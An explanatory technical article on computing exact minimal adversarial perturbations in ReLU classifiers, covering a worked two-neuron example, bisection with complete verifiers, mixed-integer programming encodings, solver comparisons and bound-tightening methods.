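# Computing minimal adversarial perturbations exactly in large ReLU networks

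## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is and when a bound on it is exact

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a scanned digit to one of the ten numerals. The program is usually a neural network, and its input is a list of numbers. For example, an image from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit.

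In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. The changes were too faint for a person to notice, but AlexNet labelled the altered photographs as ostriches. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples. They also formulated the problem of finding the closest one to a given input, noted that solving it exactly is hard in general, and used an approximation.

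A program can find the smallest adversarial perturbation in a ReLU network exactly if it has enough time, but often it does not. For large networks, researchers therefore tend to know the exact size of the smallest perturbation for some test inputs and only a lower and an upper bound for the rest.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, t), so it leaves a positive input t unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In a ReLU network, every hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The last layer computes the logits by weighted sums alone.

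Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network computes only weighted sums, so the logits are linear functions of the input, plus constants. A linear region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps the same on/off state. Its sides are flat because on each side the weighted sum entering some ReLU equals zero.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use. They call a region defined by on/off states an "activation region". The choice of definition matters very little for measuring distances, though it matters a good deal for counting regions. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out that two neighbouring activation regions may have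 the same linear function, so a method that uses on/off states may split regions needlessly, but it always works with the correct function.

### The problem

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured, and three norms are standard. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the l2 norm is the straight-line length, and the l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. An l∞ perturbation of size 0.1 can therefore shift every pixel of an MNIST image at once by a tenth of the brightness range. None of the three norms captures what a person would notice. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* and use l1 and l∞ for consistency with earlier work.

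Write x for the input, f(x) for the network's answer, and X for the set of valid inputs, such as images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. The problem is then:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ in X, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The minimum is the exact distance of x, also called the minimum adversarial distortion, the critical epsilon or the pointwise robustness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, pose nearly the same problem but require an answer that differs from the true label. The two versions give the same distance for a correctly classified input, but a misclassified input has distance zero in theirs because it needs no perturbation.

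This is the untargeted problem, in which any wrong class counts. The targeted problem requires f(x′) = t for one chosen wrong class t. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, write the untargeted distance as the smallest of the targeted distances, and many programs compute it that way. For an MNIST digit, this requires solving nine targeted problems, one for each wrong digit. Lower bounds combine in the same way, and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses the smallest targeted bound as the untargeted bound.

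The definition of a minimal adversarial perturbation needs a convention for ties, which occur on the border between two classes, where their logits are equal. If a tie does not count as a changed answer, there is no closest adversarial example, because a slightly closer one always exists. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, count a tie as a change, so the minimum lies on the border. Bastani and colleagues instead take the infimum, the largest lower bound on the distances to adversarial examples. The two conventions give the same number except in rare cases where a rival class's logit equals the winner's without ever exceeding it.

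### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The true class has a constant score of 2, and the only other class has the score h1 + h2. Every point of the plane is a valid input. At the input (−0.5, 0), both sums equal −0.5, so both ReLUs are off, the other class scores 0, and the network classifies the input correctly by a margin of 2. The predicted class changes where h1 + h2 reaches 2.

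Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, and here each pattern has its own region.

| h1 | h2 | Region | Rival score | Nearest changed point | l∞ distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | none | – | – |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | (0.75, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.77 |
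| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 | (0.75, −1.25) | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The input lies in the region where both ReLUs are off. The rival class's score is zero throughout that region, so no point in it changes the predicted class.

Where both ReLUs are active, the x2 terms cancel and the rival class's score is 2·x1, which reaches 2 at x1 = 1. The first coordinate must increase from −0.5 to 1, and the second can stay the same, so the perturbation has size 1.5 in all three norms.

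Where only h1 is on, x1 + x2 has to rise by 2.5, from −0.5 to 2. The l∞ norm measures only the larger of the two coordinate changes, so it is smallest when both coordinates rise by 1.25, ending at (0.75, 1.25). The formula x1 + x2 holds only inside this region, so h2 must be off at that point. It is off, because x1 − x2 is −0.5 there. The smallest l2 perturbation ends at the same point and has norm √(1.25² + 1.25²), about 1.77. The region where only h2 is on is the mirror image.

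The exact distance is therefore 1.25 in l∞, reached at (0.75, 1.25) and at its mirror image, and 1.5 in l2, reached at (1, 0). Changing the norm changed both the distance and the region that contains the nearest point. Croce and colleagues give the distance from x to a flat border w·x + b = 0 as |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w, which is l1 for distances in l∞ and l2 for distances in l2. The slanted border x1 + x2 = 2 is therefore 2.5/2 away in l∞ and 2.5/√2 away in l2, while the upright border x1 = 1 is 1.5 away in both. Slanted borders are closer in l∞ because it measures only the largest change to any coordinate, so a perturbation can change many coordinates by the same amount and be no larger than if it changed one.

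Neither answer lies in the region that contains the input. Bastani and colleagues search only that region to keep their computation tractable, and on this network such a search would find nothing. The minimal distance also depends on which inputs are valid. If both coordinates had to stay between −1 and 1, the points (0.75, ±1.25) would be excluded and the l∞ distance would rise to 1.5.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the gap between them

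Nobody can tabulate the regions of a large network like this, so researchers close in on the exact distance from two sides.

Researchers bound the exact distance from above with attacks, which are searches for adversarial examples, mostly guided by gradients. An adversarial example at distance d, the attack distance, proves that the exact distance is at most d, but it is no evidence that nothing closer exists. An attack on the small network that found (1, 0) would report an l∞ distance of 1.5, which is a fifth too high, and its output would not reveal the error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticizes real attacks for the same lack of any measure of how close they got. Croce and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network in a way that let them compute the exact l2 distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, then ran the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack on those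 images. The attack distance was at least 10% too large on 2,330 of them, and 235% too large in the worst case.

A certified radius is a lower bound on the exact distance, because a proof rules out every adversarial example within it. In the small network, an l∞ perturbation of at most 0.25 changes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 by at most 0.5 each, so neither rises above zero, both ReLUs stay off and the rival's score stays at 0. This makes 0.25 a certified radius, though it is only a fifth of the exact distance. Beyond 0.25, both ReLUs become unstable, meaning that their inputs may take either sign over the allowed perturbations, and this argument no longer works.

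Stronger proofs usually go through a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every behaviour of the true network and some others. If the relaxation contains no adversarial example within some radius, neither does the network. If the relaxation does contain one, it may not exist in the true network, so the result is inconclusive. The certified radius can therefore be much smaller than the exact distance. Tjeng and colleagues compared several such bounds with exact values on small MNIST networks, and the best certified l∞ radius, averaged over 100 images, was less than half the exact distance.

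An input's bracket is the interval from the best certified radius to the best attack distance. For the small network, it so far runs from 0.25 to 1.5. The exact distance may lie anywhere inside, so the midpoint is not necessarily a good estimate. A bound becomes exact when the two ends meet, which happens when an adversarial example is known at distance d and there is a proof that none lies closer. Because computers work with finitely many digits, in practice the ends only need to agree to within a stated tolerance. Carlini and colleagues used 0.001.

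The usual way to close a bracket is with a threshold query, a yes-or-no question about whether any adversarial example lies within a given radius ε of x. For the small network in l∞, the answer at ε = 1 is no, since the rival's score gets no higher than 1.5 within that radius. At ε = 1.3 the answer is yes, because (0.75, 1.25) is an adversarial example within that radius. *Reluplex* (2017), which describes an early verifier of the same name, poses the query as a test of "local robustness", and this is still the standard form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's verification competition, where each task consists of a network, a property such as robustness within ε, and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer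 loses 150.

A complete verifier is a program that answers every threshold query correctly if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster and may answer "unknown", but its certificates are valid. Working through the table above by hand is complete verification because it covers every region, but larger networks have too many regions for this. One of the smaller convolutional MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 4,804 ReLUs, so it has 2^4804 conceivable on/off patterns. Even if most of those never occur, no computer could list the rest. Practical complete verifiers instead use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and drops every case that its bound settles. This is still slow in the worst case. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether an l∞ adversarial example exists within a given radius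 of an input to a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries. An input on which it runs out of time or memory is called an unsolved point.

With a complete verifier, bisection yields the exact distance to any tolerance. Carlini and colleagues start with an attack distance as the upper end and zero as the lower end, query a radius in between, and move one end according to the answer. On the small network, with the bracket from 0 to 1.5, the l∞ queries would go:

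- at 0.75, no, so the lower end rises to 0.75;
- at 1.125, no, so it rises to 1.125;
- at 1.3125, yes, so the upper end falls to 1.3125 or lower, depending on which adversarial example the verifier returns.

Bisection needs at most eleven queries to bring the gap between the lower and upper bounds under 0.001. Carlini and colleagues ran a good attack first because a closer starting point reduces the number of queries. If a query times out, the bisection can't continue and the gap remains.

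### One input and a whole test set

The exact distance is defined for a single input. Many papers instead report the adversarial error, which is the share of test points that the network misclassifies, either unperturbed or after some perturbation within a fixed radius. The complement of this error is called adversarial accuracy or robust accuracy.

Computing the exact adversarial error at a given radius requires settling one threshold query at that radius for each correctly classified test point, but it doesn't require exact distances. For example, an input whose distance is only known to lie between 0.12 and 0.30 is already settled for ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues used this method to get the first exact adversarial errors for MNIST classifiers. One of their networks misclassifies 1.89% of the unperturbed test images and has an adversarial error of exactly 4.38% at an l∞ radius of 0.1.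 Previously, the attack they compared against had shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and the best proof had shown that it was at most 5.82%. The adversarial error depends only on which side of 0.1 each image's distance falls, so an image at distance 0.11 counts the same as one at distance 0.4.

When some queries remain unresolved, the adversarial error can only be bounded. It is at least the share of points that the network misclassifies or an attack succeeds on, and at most the share that lacks a certificate. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) combined two incomplete verifiers and certified 36% of the inputs to an MNIST network, while the robust accuracy could have been as high as 48%.

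If the exact distance is known for every test point, the adversarial error at any radius is the share of points whose distance is within that radius. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve of error against radius, because the curves of two networks can cross, so their ranking may depend on the radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they found that 17 defended networks moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking as the radius varied, though they used attacks, which give only upper bounds on the distances. Bastani and colleagues had earlier proposed reporting both the share of points within a radius ε and the mean distance among those points. The mean distinguishes a network that fails under perturbations just smaller than ε from one that fails under much smaller ones, but it cannot be computed from threshold queries at a single ε.

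A mean distance is hard to interpret unless the paper says whether it leaves out misclassified points, sets their distances to zero or includes them as they are. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes that an answer is stable. A stable answer can still be wrong, and a network that confidently classifies a 4 as a 9 may do so over a wide radius. The adversarial error counts such a point as a failure at every radius, but the exact distance to a change in the network's answer is large and would raise the mean.

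## Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program expresses the minimisation as linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software then searches directly for the smallest perturbation, whereas bisection finds the exact distance through a series of yes-or-no questions.

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, such as 3p + 2q ≥ 6. These constraints define a convex region, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and solvers can handle many thousands of variables. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be integers, which here means 0 or 1. These variables can express either-or choices, but they make the problem NP-hard in general. Businesses use MILPs for scheduling, packing and routing, so commercial solvers such as Gurobi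 and CPLEX have benefited from decades of engineering.

The only discrete choices in a ReLU network are whether each ReLU is on or off. Once these states are fixed, finding the nearest point in l1 or l∞ that the network classifies differently is a linear program. Each row of the small network's table amounted to solving one of these programs. The MILP represents each ReLU's state with a binary variable, and the solver selects the pattern of states.

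### One ReLU as four inequalities

Write z for the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y for its output, and suppose that z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = max(0, z) with one binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on:

y ≥ z

y ≥ 0

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

a ∈ {0, 1}

To see that this is correct, take the two values of a in turn.

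If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The first inequality then requires z ≤ 0, so the solver can choose a = 0 only where the ReLU outputs zero. The fourth inequality becomes z ≥ l, which holds anyway.

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, and together with y ≥ z it gives y = z. The second inequality then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. At z = 0 the solver can choose either value of a, and both give y = 0.

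The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, however loose. Invalid bounds could exclude inputs that the network can receive, possibly including the nearest adversarial example. l and u are computed before the search starts. If they have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and can be written as y = z or y = 0, without a binary variable. The encoding therefore needs one binary variable per unstable ReLU, plus a few for the other choices described below.

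Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used an earlier version of this encoding, with a single large constant M in place of both −l and u. Operations researchers call this the big-M method. Their program treats the input as a variable too, instead of fixing one test point, and finds the smallest l1 perturbation that changes the classification of at least one input that the network assigns to a given class with enough confidence. The confidence requirement excludes inputs on the border between two classes, which need no perturbation. The result describes the whole network, but it is slow to compute. One network with 60 inputs and only 70 hidden neurons took 2,247 seconds, with the search running in parallel on many processors.

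### Pooling, rival classes and norms

Many image networks also contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values z1, …, zm. Tjeng and colleagues give each value a binary variable ai and require exactly one of these variables to equal 1. For every i they add y ≥ zi and

y ≤ zi + (1 − ai)(vi − li),

where li is the lower bound of zi, and vi is the largest upper bound among the other values. For the value with ai = 1, the two inequalities give y = zi. Since y is also at least as large as every other value, it is the maximum. For the other values the second inequality has no effect, because zi − li is never negative and y never exceeds vi. A value that is always smaller than some other value can never be the maximum, so the program leaves it out.

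The changed answer is easy to express in a targeted problem: the target class's logit must be at least as large as the original class's, so a tie counts as a change. The untargeted problem needs an "or" over the rival classes. Cheng and colleagues give each rival class i a binary variable ci and require

logit of class i ≥ logit of the original class − M(1 − ci),

with M large enough that the inequality holds automatically when ci = 0. If the variables ci must add up to at least 1, at least one rival has to catch up. (In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues required two.) Tjeng and colleagues instead apply the encoding of the maximum to the rivals' logits. Either way, a single program replaces the nine targeted problems for an MNIST digit.

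Classifiers often end in a softmax layer, which uses exponentials to turn the logits into probabilities. Linear inequalities cannot express an exponential exactly, but the program can leave this layer out because softmax preserves the order of the classes. Cheng and colleagues prove that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its logit is larger by at least ln α, so the program can also express this confidence requirement as a linear inequality.

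What remains is the objective, which depends on the norm. Write x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one.

- For l∞, the program has one extra variable ε, with ε ≥ x′j − xj and ε ≥ xj − x′j for every coordinate j, and it minimises ε. At the minimum, ε equals the largest absolute change.
- For l1, there is one extra variable δj for each coordinate, with the same two inequalities, and the program minimises their sum.
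- For l2, the program minimises the sum of the squares (x′j − xj)². This needs no extra variables, but the objective is no longer linear, so the solver must be able to handle mixed-integer quadratic programs.

None of the three adds a binary variable. Limits on valid inputs, such as 0 ≤ x′j ≤ 1 for pixels, are already linear.

### Solving the small network

In the small network, the point (1, 0) is an adversarial example at distance 1.5 from the input (−0.5, 0) in all three norms. Nothing closer can differ from the input by more than 1.5 in either coordinate, so the search can stay within that radius. There x1 runs from −2 to 1 and x2 from −1.5 to 1.5, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between l = −3.5 and u = 2.5. The program for l∞ is:

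minimise ε, subject to

- −ε ≤ x1 + 0.5 ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε and ε ≤ 1.5;
- h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 2.5·a1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 3.5(1 − a1);
- h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 2.5·a2 and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 3.5(1 − a2);
- h1 + h2 ≥ 2;
- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1.

A solver first solves a relaxation in which the binary variables a1 and a2 may take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, and its minimum is a lower bound on the minimum of the original problem. The solver then branches by fixing one binary variable at 0 in one case and at 1 in the other. It solves the relaxation of each case and continues branching as needed.

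| Variables fixed | Smallest ε in the relaxation |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a1 = 0 | 0.9 |
| a1 = 1 | 0.625 |
| a1 = 0, a2 = 0 | infeasible |
| a1 = 0, a2 = 1 | 1.25 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 1.25 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 1.5 |

The first relaxation gives a lower bound of 0, which is useless. After the solver branches on a1, the two cases have lower bounds of 0.9 and 0.625. Every solution belongs to one of these cases, so the exact distance is at least 0.625.

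Suppose the solver next splits the case a1 = 0 on a2. With a2 = 0, both ReLUs are off, the rival scores 0, and no solution exists. With a2 = 1, the minimum is 1.25, at (0.75, −1.25). All binary variables are now fixed, so this point is a real adversarial example. The solver's best solution is now 1.25, but its best bound is still 0.625 because the case a1 = 1 remains open.

Splitting that case gives two cases with lower bounds of 1.25 and 1.5. No open case can now contain a solution below 1.25, so the best bound rises to 1.25. This equals the value of the best solution found, so 1.25 is the exact minimum.

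The solver's best solution gives an attack distance, which is the upper end of the input's bracket, and its best bound gives a certified radius, which is the lower end. Both are valid throughout the search, so a solver that runs out of time still returns a bracket.

Here the solver checked all four patterns, so branching saved no work. In a larger network, branching saves work when the relaxation of a case gives a bound no better than the best solution found so far, because the solver drops that case without splitting it further. For example, if the bound for a1 = 1 had been 1.3, the search would have ended there.

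For the other norms, only the objective changes. In l1 and l2, the smallest of the four minima is 1.5, attained at (1, 0), where both ReLUs are on.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), leading verifiers no longer rely solely on a compact MILP; the dominant approach still branches on ReLU states but combines this with bounds from other methods.

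### Why the first bound is zero

At the unperturbed input, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both equal −0.5, so both ReLUs output 0. In the relaxation, however, the solver can set a1 = 0.5. The upper limits on h1 are then 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and −0.5 + 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so h1 can reach 1.25. The same is true of h2. The rival's score can therefore reach 2.5, above the required 2, without any perturbation.

In general, with a free to vary between 0 and 1, the largest output the relaxation allows is

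y = u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (z, y) = (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, it encloses a triangle above the graph of the ReLU. The farther apart l and u are, the larger the triangle and the more output the relaxation allows when the true output is zero.

The bounds −3.5 and 2.5 are the best possible for this search region, but they are far apart because the region is large. Shrinking the radius to 1.25, the exact distance, would give l = −3 and u = 2. The relaxed rival's score could still be exactly 2 at the unperturbed input, so the first bound would still be 0. At a radius of 0.9, l is −2.3, u is 1.3, and the relaxed rival's score is at most 1.95 in the region. The relaxation then proves without branching that no adversarial example lies within 0.9.

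This is one reason why a threshold query at a small radius is usually much easier than finding the exact distance. Another is that a query can end early. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) maximise the rival's lead over the original class within the radius. They stop as soon as the sign of the maximum is certain, because its exact size doesn't matter.

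Loose bounds make the triangle much larger than necessary. With M = 10,000 in place of both −l and u, each ReLU of the small network could output almost 5,000 at the unperturbed input. Cheng and colleagues tried this value on MNIST networks, running threshold queries on single images with a one-hour limit. On a network with 200 hidden neurons, seven of ten queries timed out. Six timed out when they calculated a separate M for each neuron from the range of its inputs, and two when they tightened the bounds further and branched on the earliest layers first. But the extra preparation slowed some easy queries. One query on a smaller network went from under a second to more than five minutes.

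Using one M for both sides also loosens the relaxation when a neuron's range is lopsided. Take a ReLU with l = −10, u = 0.5 and z = −1. With separate bounds, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.43. With M = 10 on both sides, it allows up to 4.5, nine times the most this ReLU can output on any input in the region.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at an l∞ radius of 0.1. With separate bounds, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average and never timed out. With a single M per neuron, it took about 4,600 seconds and timed out on 3% of the images. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing the neurons' bounds, which the verifier does by solving relaxations of the same encoding.

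### Comparisons with other verifiers and between solvers

Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier, MIPVerify, with Reluplex at finding exact targeted distances on MNIST, using networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units each. Reluplex also splits cases by the state of a ReLU, but it decides when to split by its own rules instead of handing the problem to a MILP solver. In l∞, MIPVerify was between a hundred and a thousand times faster. The Reluplex times came from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, so different computers may explain some of the speedup, though hardly most of it. That paper had no Reluplex times for l1 or l2. Reluplex handles l1 only with an extension and does not easily generalise to other norms, whereas a MILP needs only a new objective.

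In the same experiment, the best of four incomplete verifiers certified, on average, less than half the exact l∞ distance. Two of the four were based on linear programming, and the other two, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, were faster. The shortfall was larger in the deeper networks. Tjeng and colleagues add that an incomplete verifier does poorly on networks that weren't trained with it in mind. The networks in this experiment weren't, so the factor of two may not apply to networks trained for certification.

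Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip remain attractive for their speed. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which introduced both, reports that they are more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on small networks, which would make them at least ten times faster than MIPVerify. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the l1 distance that is within a factor of about ln n of the exact value, where n is the number of neurons.

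The results also depend on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi and two open-source solvers on the same problems, using the network with 4,804 ReLUs at radius 0.1.

| Solver | Mean time per image | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Cbc | 18.9 s | between 4.30% and 4.82% |
| GLPK | 35.8 s | between 3.50% and 7.30% |

Gurobi finished every query and gave the exact adversarial error. GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images and found fewer adversarial examples than an ordinary gradient attack. All three runs used the same encoding, so whether an input counts as solved can depend on which solver is available to the researchers.

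### Tighter and smaller encodings

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU if all that is known about z is that it lies between l and u. But z is a weighted sum of other variables, and their values can rule out more. In the small network, consider the corner (1, −1.5) of the search region. There x1 + x2 = −0.5, so h1 is really 0, but the triangle allows 1.25. Now add the inequality

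h1 ≤ x2 + a1 + 1.5(1 − a1).

The inequality holds for the true network. If a1 = 1, it becomes h1 ≤ x2 + 1, which is true because h1 = x1 + x2 and x1 is at most 1. If a1 = 0, it becomes 0 ≤ x2 + 1.5, which is true because x2 is at least −1.5. At the corner, where x2 = −1.5, the right-hand side is −0.5·a1. Since h1 cannot be negative, a1 and h1 must both be 0, even in the relaxation.

Each subset of a neuron's inputs has one such inequality, so a neuron with 100 inputs has 2^100 of them. Together they give the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, known as its convex hull. Tsay and colleagues compromise by dividing each neuron's inputs into a few groups, treating the weighted sum over each group as a single variable, and using the tightest encoding for those variables. With one group, this is equivalent to the usual encoding, and with one group per input, it is the convex hull. They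 got the best results by grouping inputs with similar weights.

They tested this on l1 distances in MNIST networks with two hidden layers, using the second most likely class as the target and a time limit of one hour. The number of problems solved was:

| Hidden units | Usual encoding | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 52 | 93 | 89 |
| 2 × 75 | 16 | 37 | 31 |
| 2 × 100 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

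Two groups did better than four in every row of the table. A tighter relaxation needs fewer branches, but each branch takes longer because the linear program is larger. On one set of CIFAR-10 threshold queries, the solver finished 40 with the usual encoding, 72 with two groups and 35 with four. Over all their experiments, Tsay and colleagues solved 25% more problems than with the usual encoding, and were 2.2 times as fast on average on problems that both encodings solved. In the table, doubling the number of hidden units from 100 to 200 reduced the number of solved problems by more than the better encoding increased it.

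No encoding that treats each neuron separately would have improved the first bound for the small network. The unperturbed input is the midpoint between the corner (1, 1.5), where h1 is 2.5, and the opposite corner (−2, −1.5), where h1 is 0, so even the convex hull allows h1 to be the average, 1.25, at that input. The other two corners allow the same value for h2. The two ReLUs cannot both reach 2.5 at the same point, but separate encodings cannot include this constraint.

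Another approach is to use fewer binary variables. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) start from the identity max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2 and examine when the absolute value needs a binary variable. Suppose a program minimises the original class's lead over a rival within a fixed radius, and a ReLU in the last hidden layer adds to that lead. If the only constraints on the ReLU's output y are y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, the minimisation lowers y to max(0, z), which is the correct output, so no binary variable is needed. A ReLU that reduces the lead still needs one, because otherwise the solver could increase its output without limit.

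Xu and colleagues report that the encoding saves half the binary variables in the last hidden layer, and prove that the same reduction is impossible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier works around this by treating each earlier layer as the last one when computing that layer's bounds. The encoding alone cut running time by up to 34.4% compared with the standard MILP, and the full verifier took up to 58.3% less time than MIPVerify. These figures are for threshold queries, where the network's output is in the objective. When a program minimises distance, the output is in a constraint instead, so the gains may not apply.

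*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for better MILP formulations by having a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, write them as short Python programs. Gurobi ran each program on easy examples with known answers, and the system discarded any formulation that gave a wrong optimum and could not be repaired. A language model then read the solver's statistics, such as the number of branches and the quality of the first bound, and suggested changes. The fastest formulations became parents for the next round, and the search ran for five rounds.

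One test problem was computing the targeted l1 distance in a small ReLU network. Unlike the baseline, the winning formulation splits each coordinate's change into an upward part and a downward part, each with its own limit, and replaces the single M for each neuron with separate values l and u. On 100 harder examples, with 160 hidden units and a limit of ten minutes each, it cut the typical time from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds and raised the number solved from 71 to 86.

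The second change found by the search was already known. Yuan and colleagues cite Tjeng and colleagues for this problem, but their baseline uses the symmetric M that Tjeng and colleagues had shown to be much slower. The search's gain over the best published encoding is therefore probably less than threefold.

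## Bounding each neuron before the search

How much searching remains depends largely on how tight the bounds l and u are on z, the weighted sum that enters each ReLU.

A stable ReLU, whose bounds have the same sign, needs no binary variable to choose between "on" and "off", because one of the two options covers either no allowed input or only inputs with z = 0, where both options give the same output. Leaving the variable out halves the number of on/off patterns. In the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that an average of only 121 ReLUs per image were unstable at an l∞ radius of 0.1.

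A unit counts as unstable when the verifier has not proved the sign of its input, even if that sign never changes. For example, a unit with l = −3 and u = 0.2 is unstable even if its input never rises above −1. Better bounds can make such a unit stable, and they shrink the triangle for the units that stay unstable.

In the small network, an l∞ perturbation of size at most r keeps both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 between l = −0.5 − 2r and u = −0.5 + 2r. Both ReLUs are therefore stable for r below 0.25 and unstable for larger r. To certify a larger radius without branching, the verifier must prove that the rival's score, h1 + h2, stays below 2.

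### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method works forward through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes z = w1·y1 + … + wn·yn + b, and each yj is known to lie between Lj and Uj. Then z is largest when every yj with a positive weight is at its upper end and every yj with a negative weight is at its lower end:

u = b + Σj (wj⁺·Uj + wj⁻·Lj)

l = b + Σj (wj⁺·Lj + wj⁻·Uj)

Here wj⁺ = max(wj, 0) and wj⁻ = min(wj, 0). The ReLU's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), which become the next layer's L and U. The calculation takes a few matrix multiplications, about as much compute as running the network on a handful of inputs.

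For l∞ perturbations, interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds in the first layer, because the input coordinates vary independently. Later layers are different. Their inputs all depend on the same image and usually can't reach their extremes together. In the small network, h1 is largest when x2 = r and h2 is largest when x2 = −r. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima anyway and bounds the rival's score by

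2(2r − 0.5) = 4r − 1.

This is below 2 when r is below 0.75, so interval arithmetic certifies every radius below 0.75. The exact distance is 1.25.

Loose bounds on one layer widen the bounds on the next, so the error compounds with depth. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounds typically grow exponentially with the number of layers.

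### The linear-programming bound

A linear program can account for the dependence between units that interval arithmetic leaves out. The verifier finds a unit's upper bound u by maximising z subject to the constraints of all the earlier layers, and its lower bound l by minimising z subject to the same constraints. These constraints tie every earlier unit to the same input, so x2 cannot be r for one unit and −r for another.

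This program represents each unstable ReLU by the triangle from the relaxed MILP, with the upper edge y = u(z − l)/(u − l) and no binary variable. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) proposed this form. Since the upper edge depends on l and u, the verifier must bound the units of one layer before it can set up the linear programs for the next.

In the small network, u − l = 4r. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives

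h1 + h2 ≤ u(2·x1 − 2l)/(4r).

The x2 terms cancel. The right-hand side is largest at x1 = r − 0.5, where it equals 1.5u = 3r − 0.75. That value is below 2 when r is below 2.75/3, so the linear program certifies radii up to about 0.917.

Bounding each unit this way takes two linear programs, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) points out, and each program grows with the depth of the unit. Bounding all 4,804 units of the MNIST network would take 9,608 linear programs for every image. The programs within one layer don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

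Ehlers tightens the bounds further by adding the property under test to each linear program. In a threshold query, the added constraint is that the network's answer has changed. The resulting l and u need to hold only for adversarial examples, so they can be much closer together.

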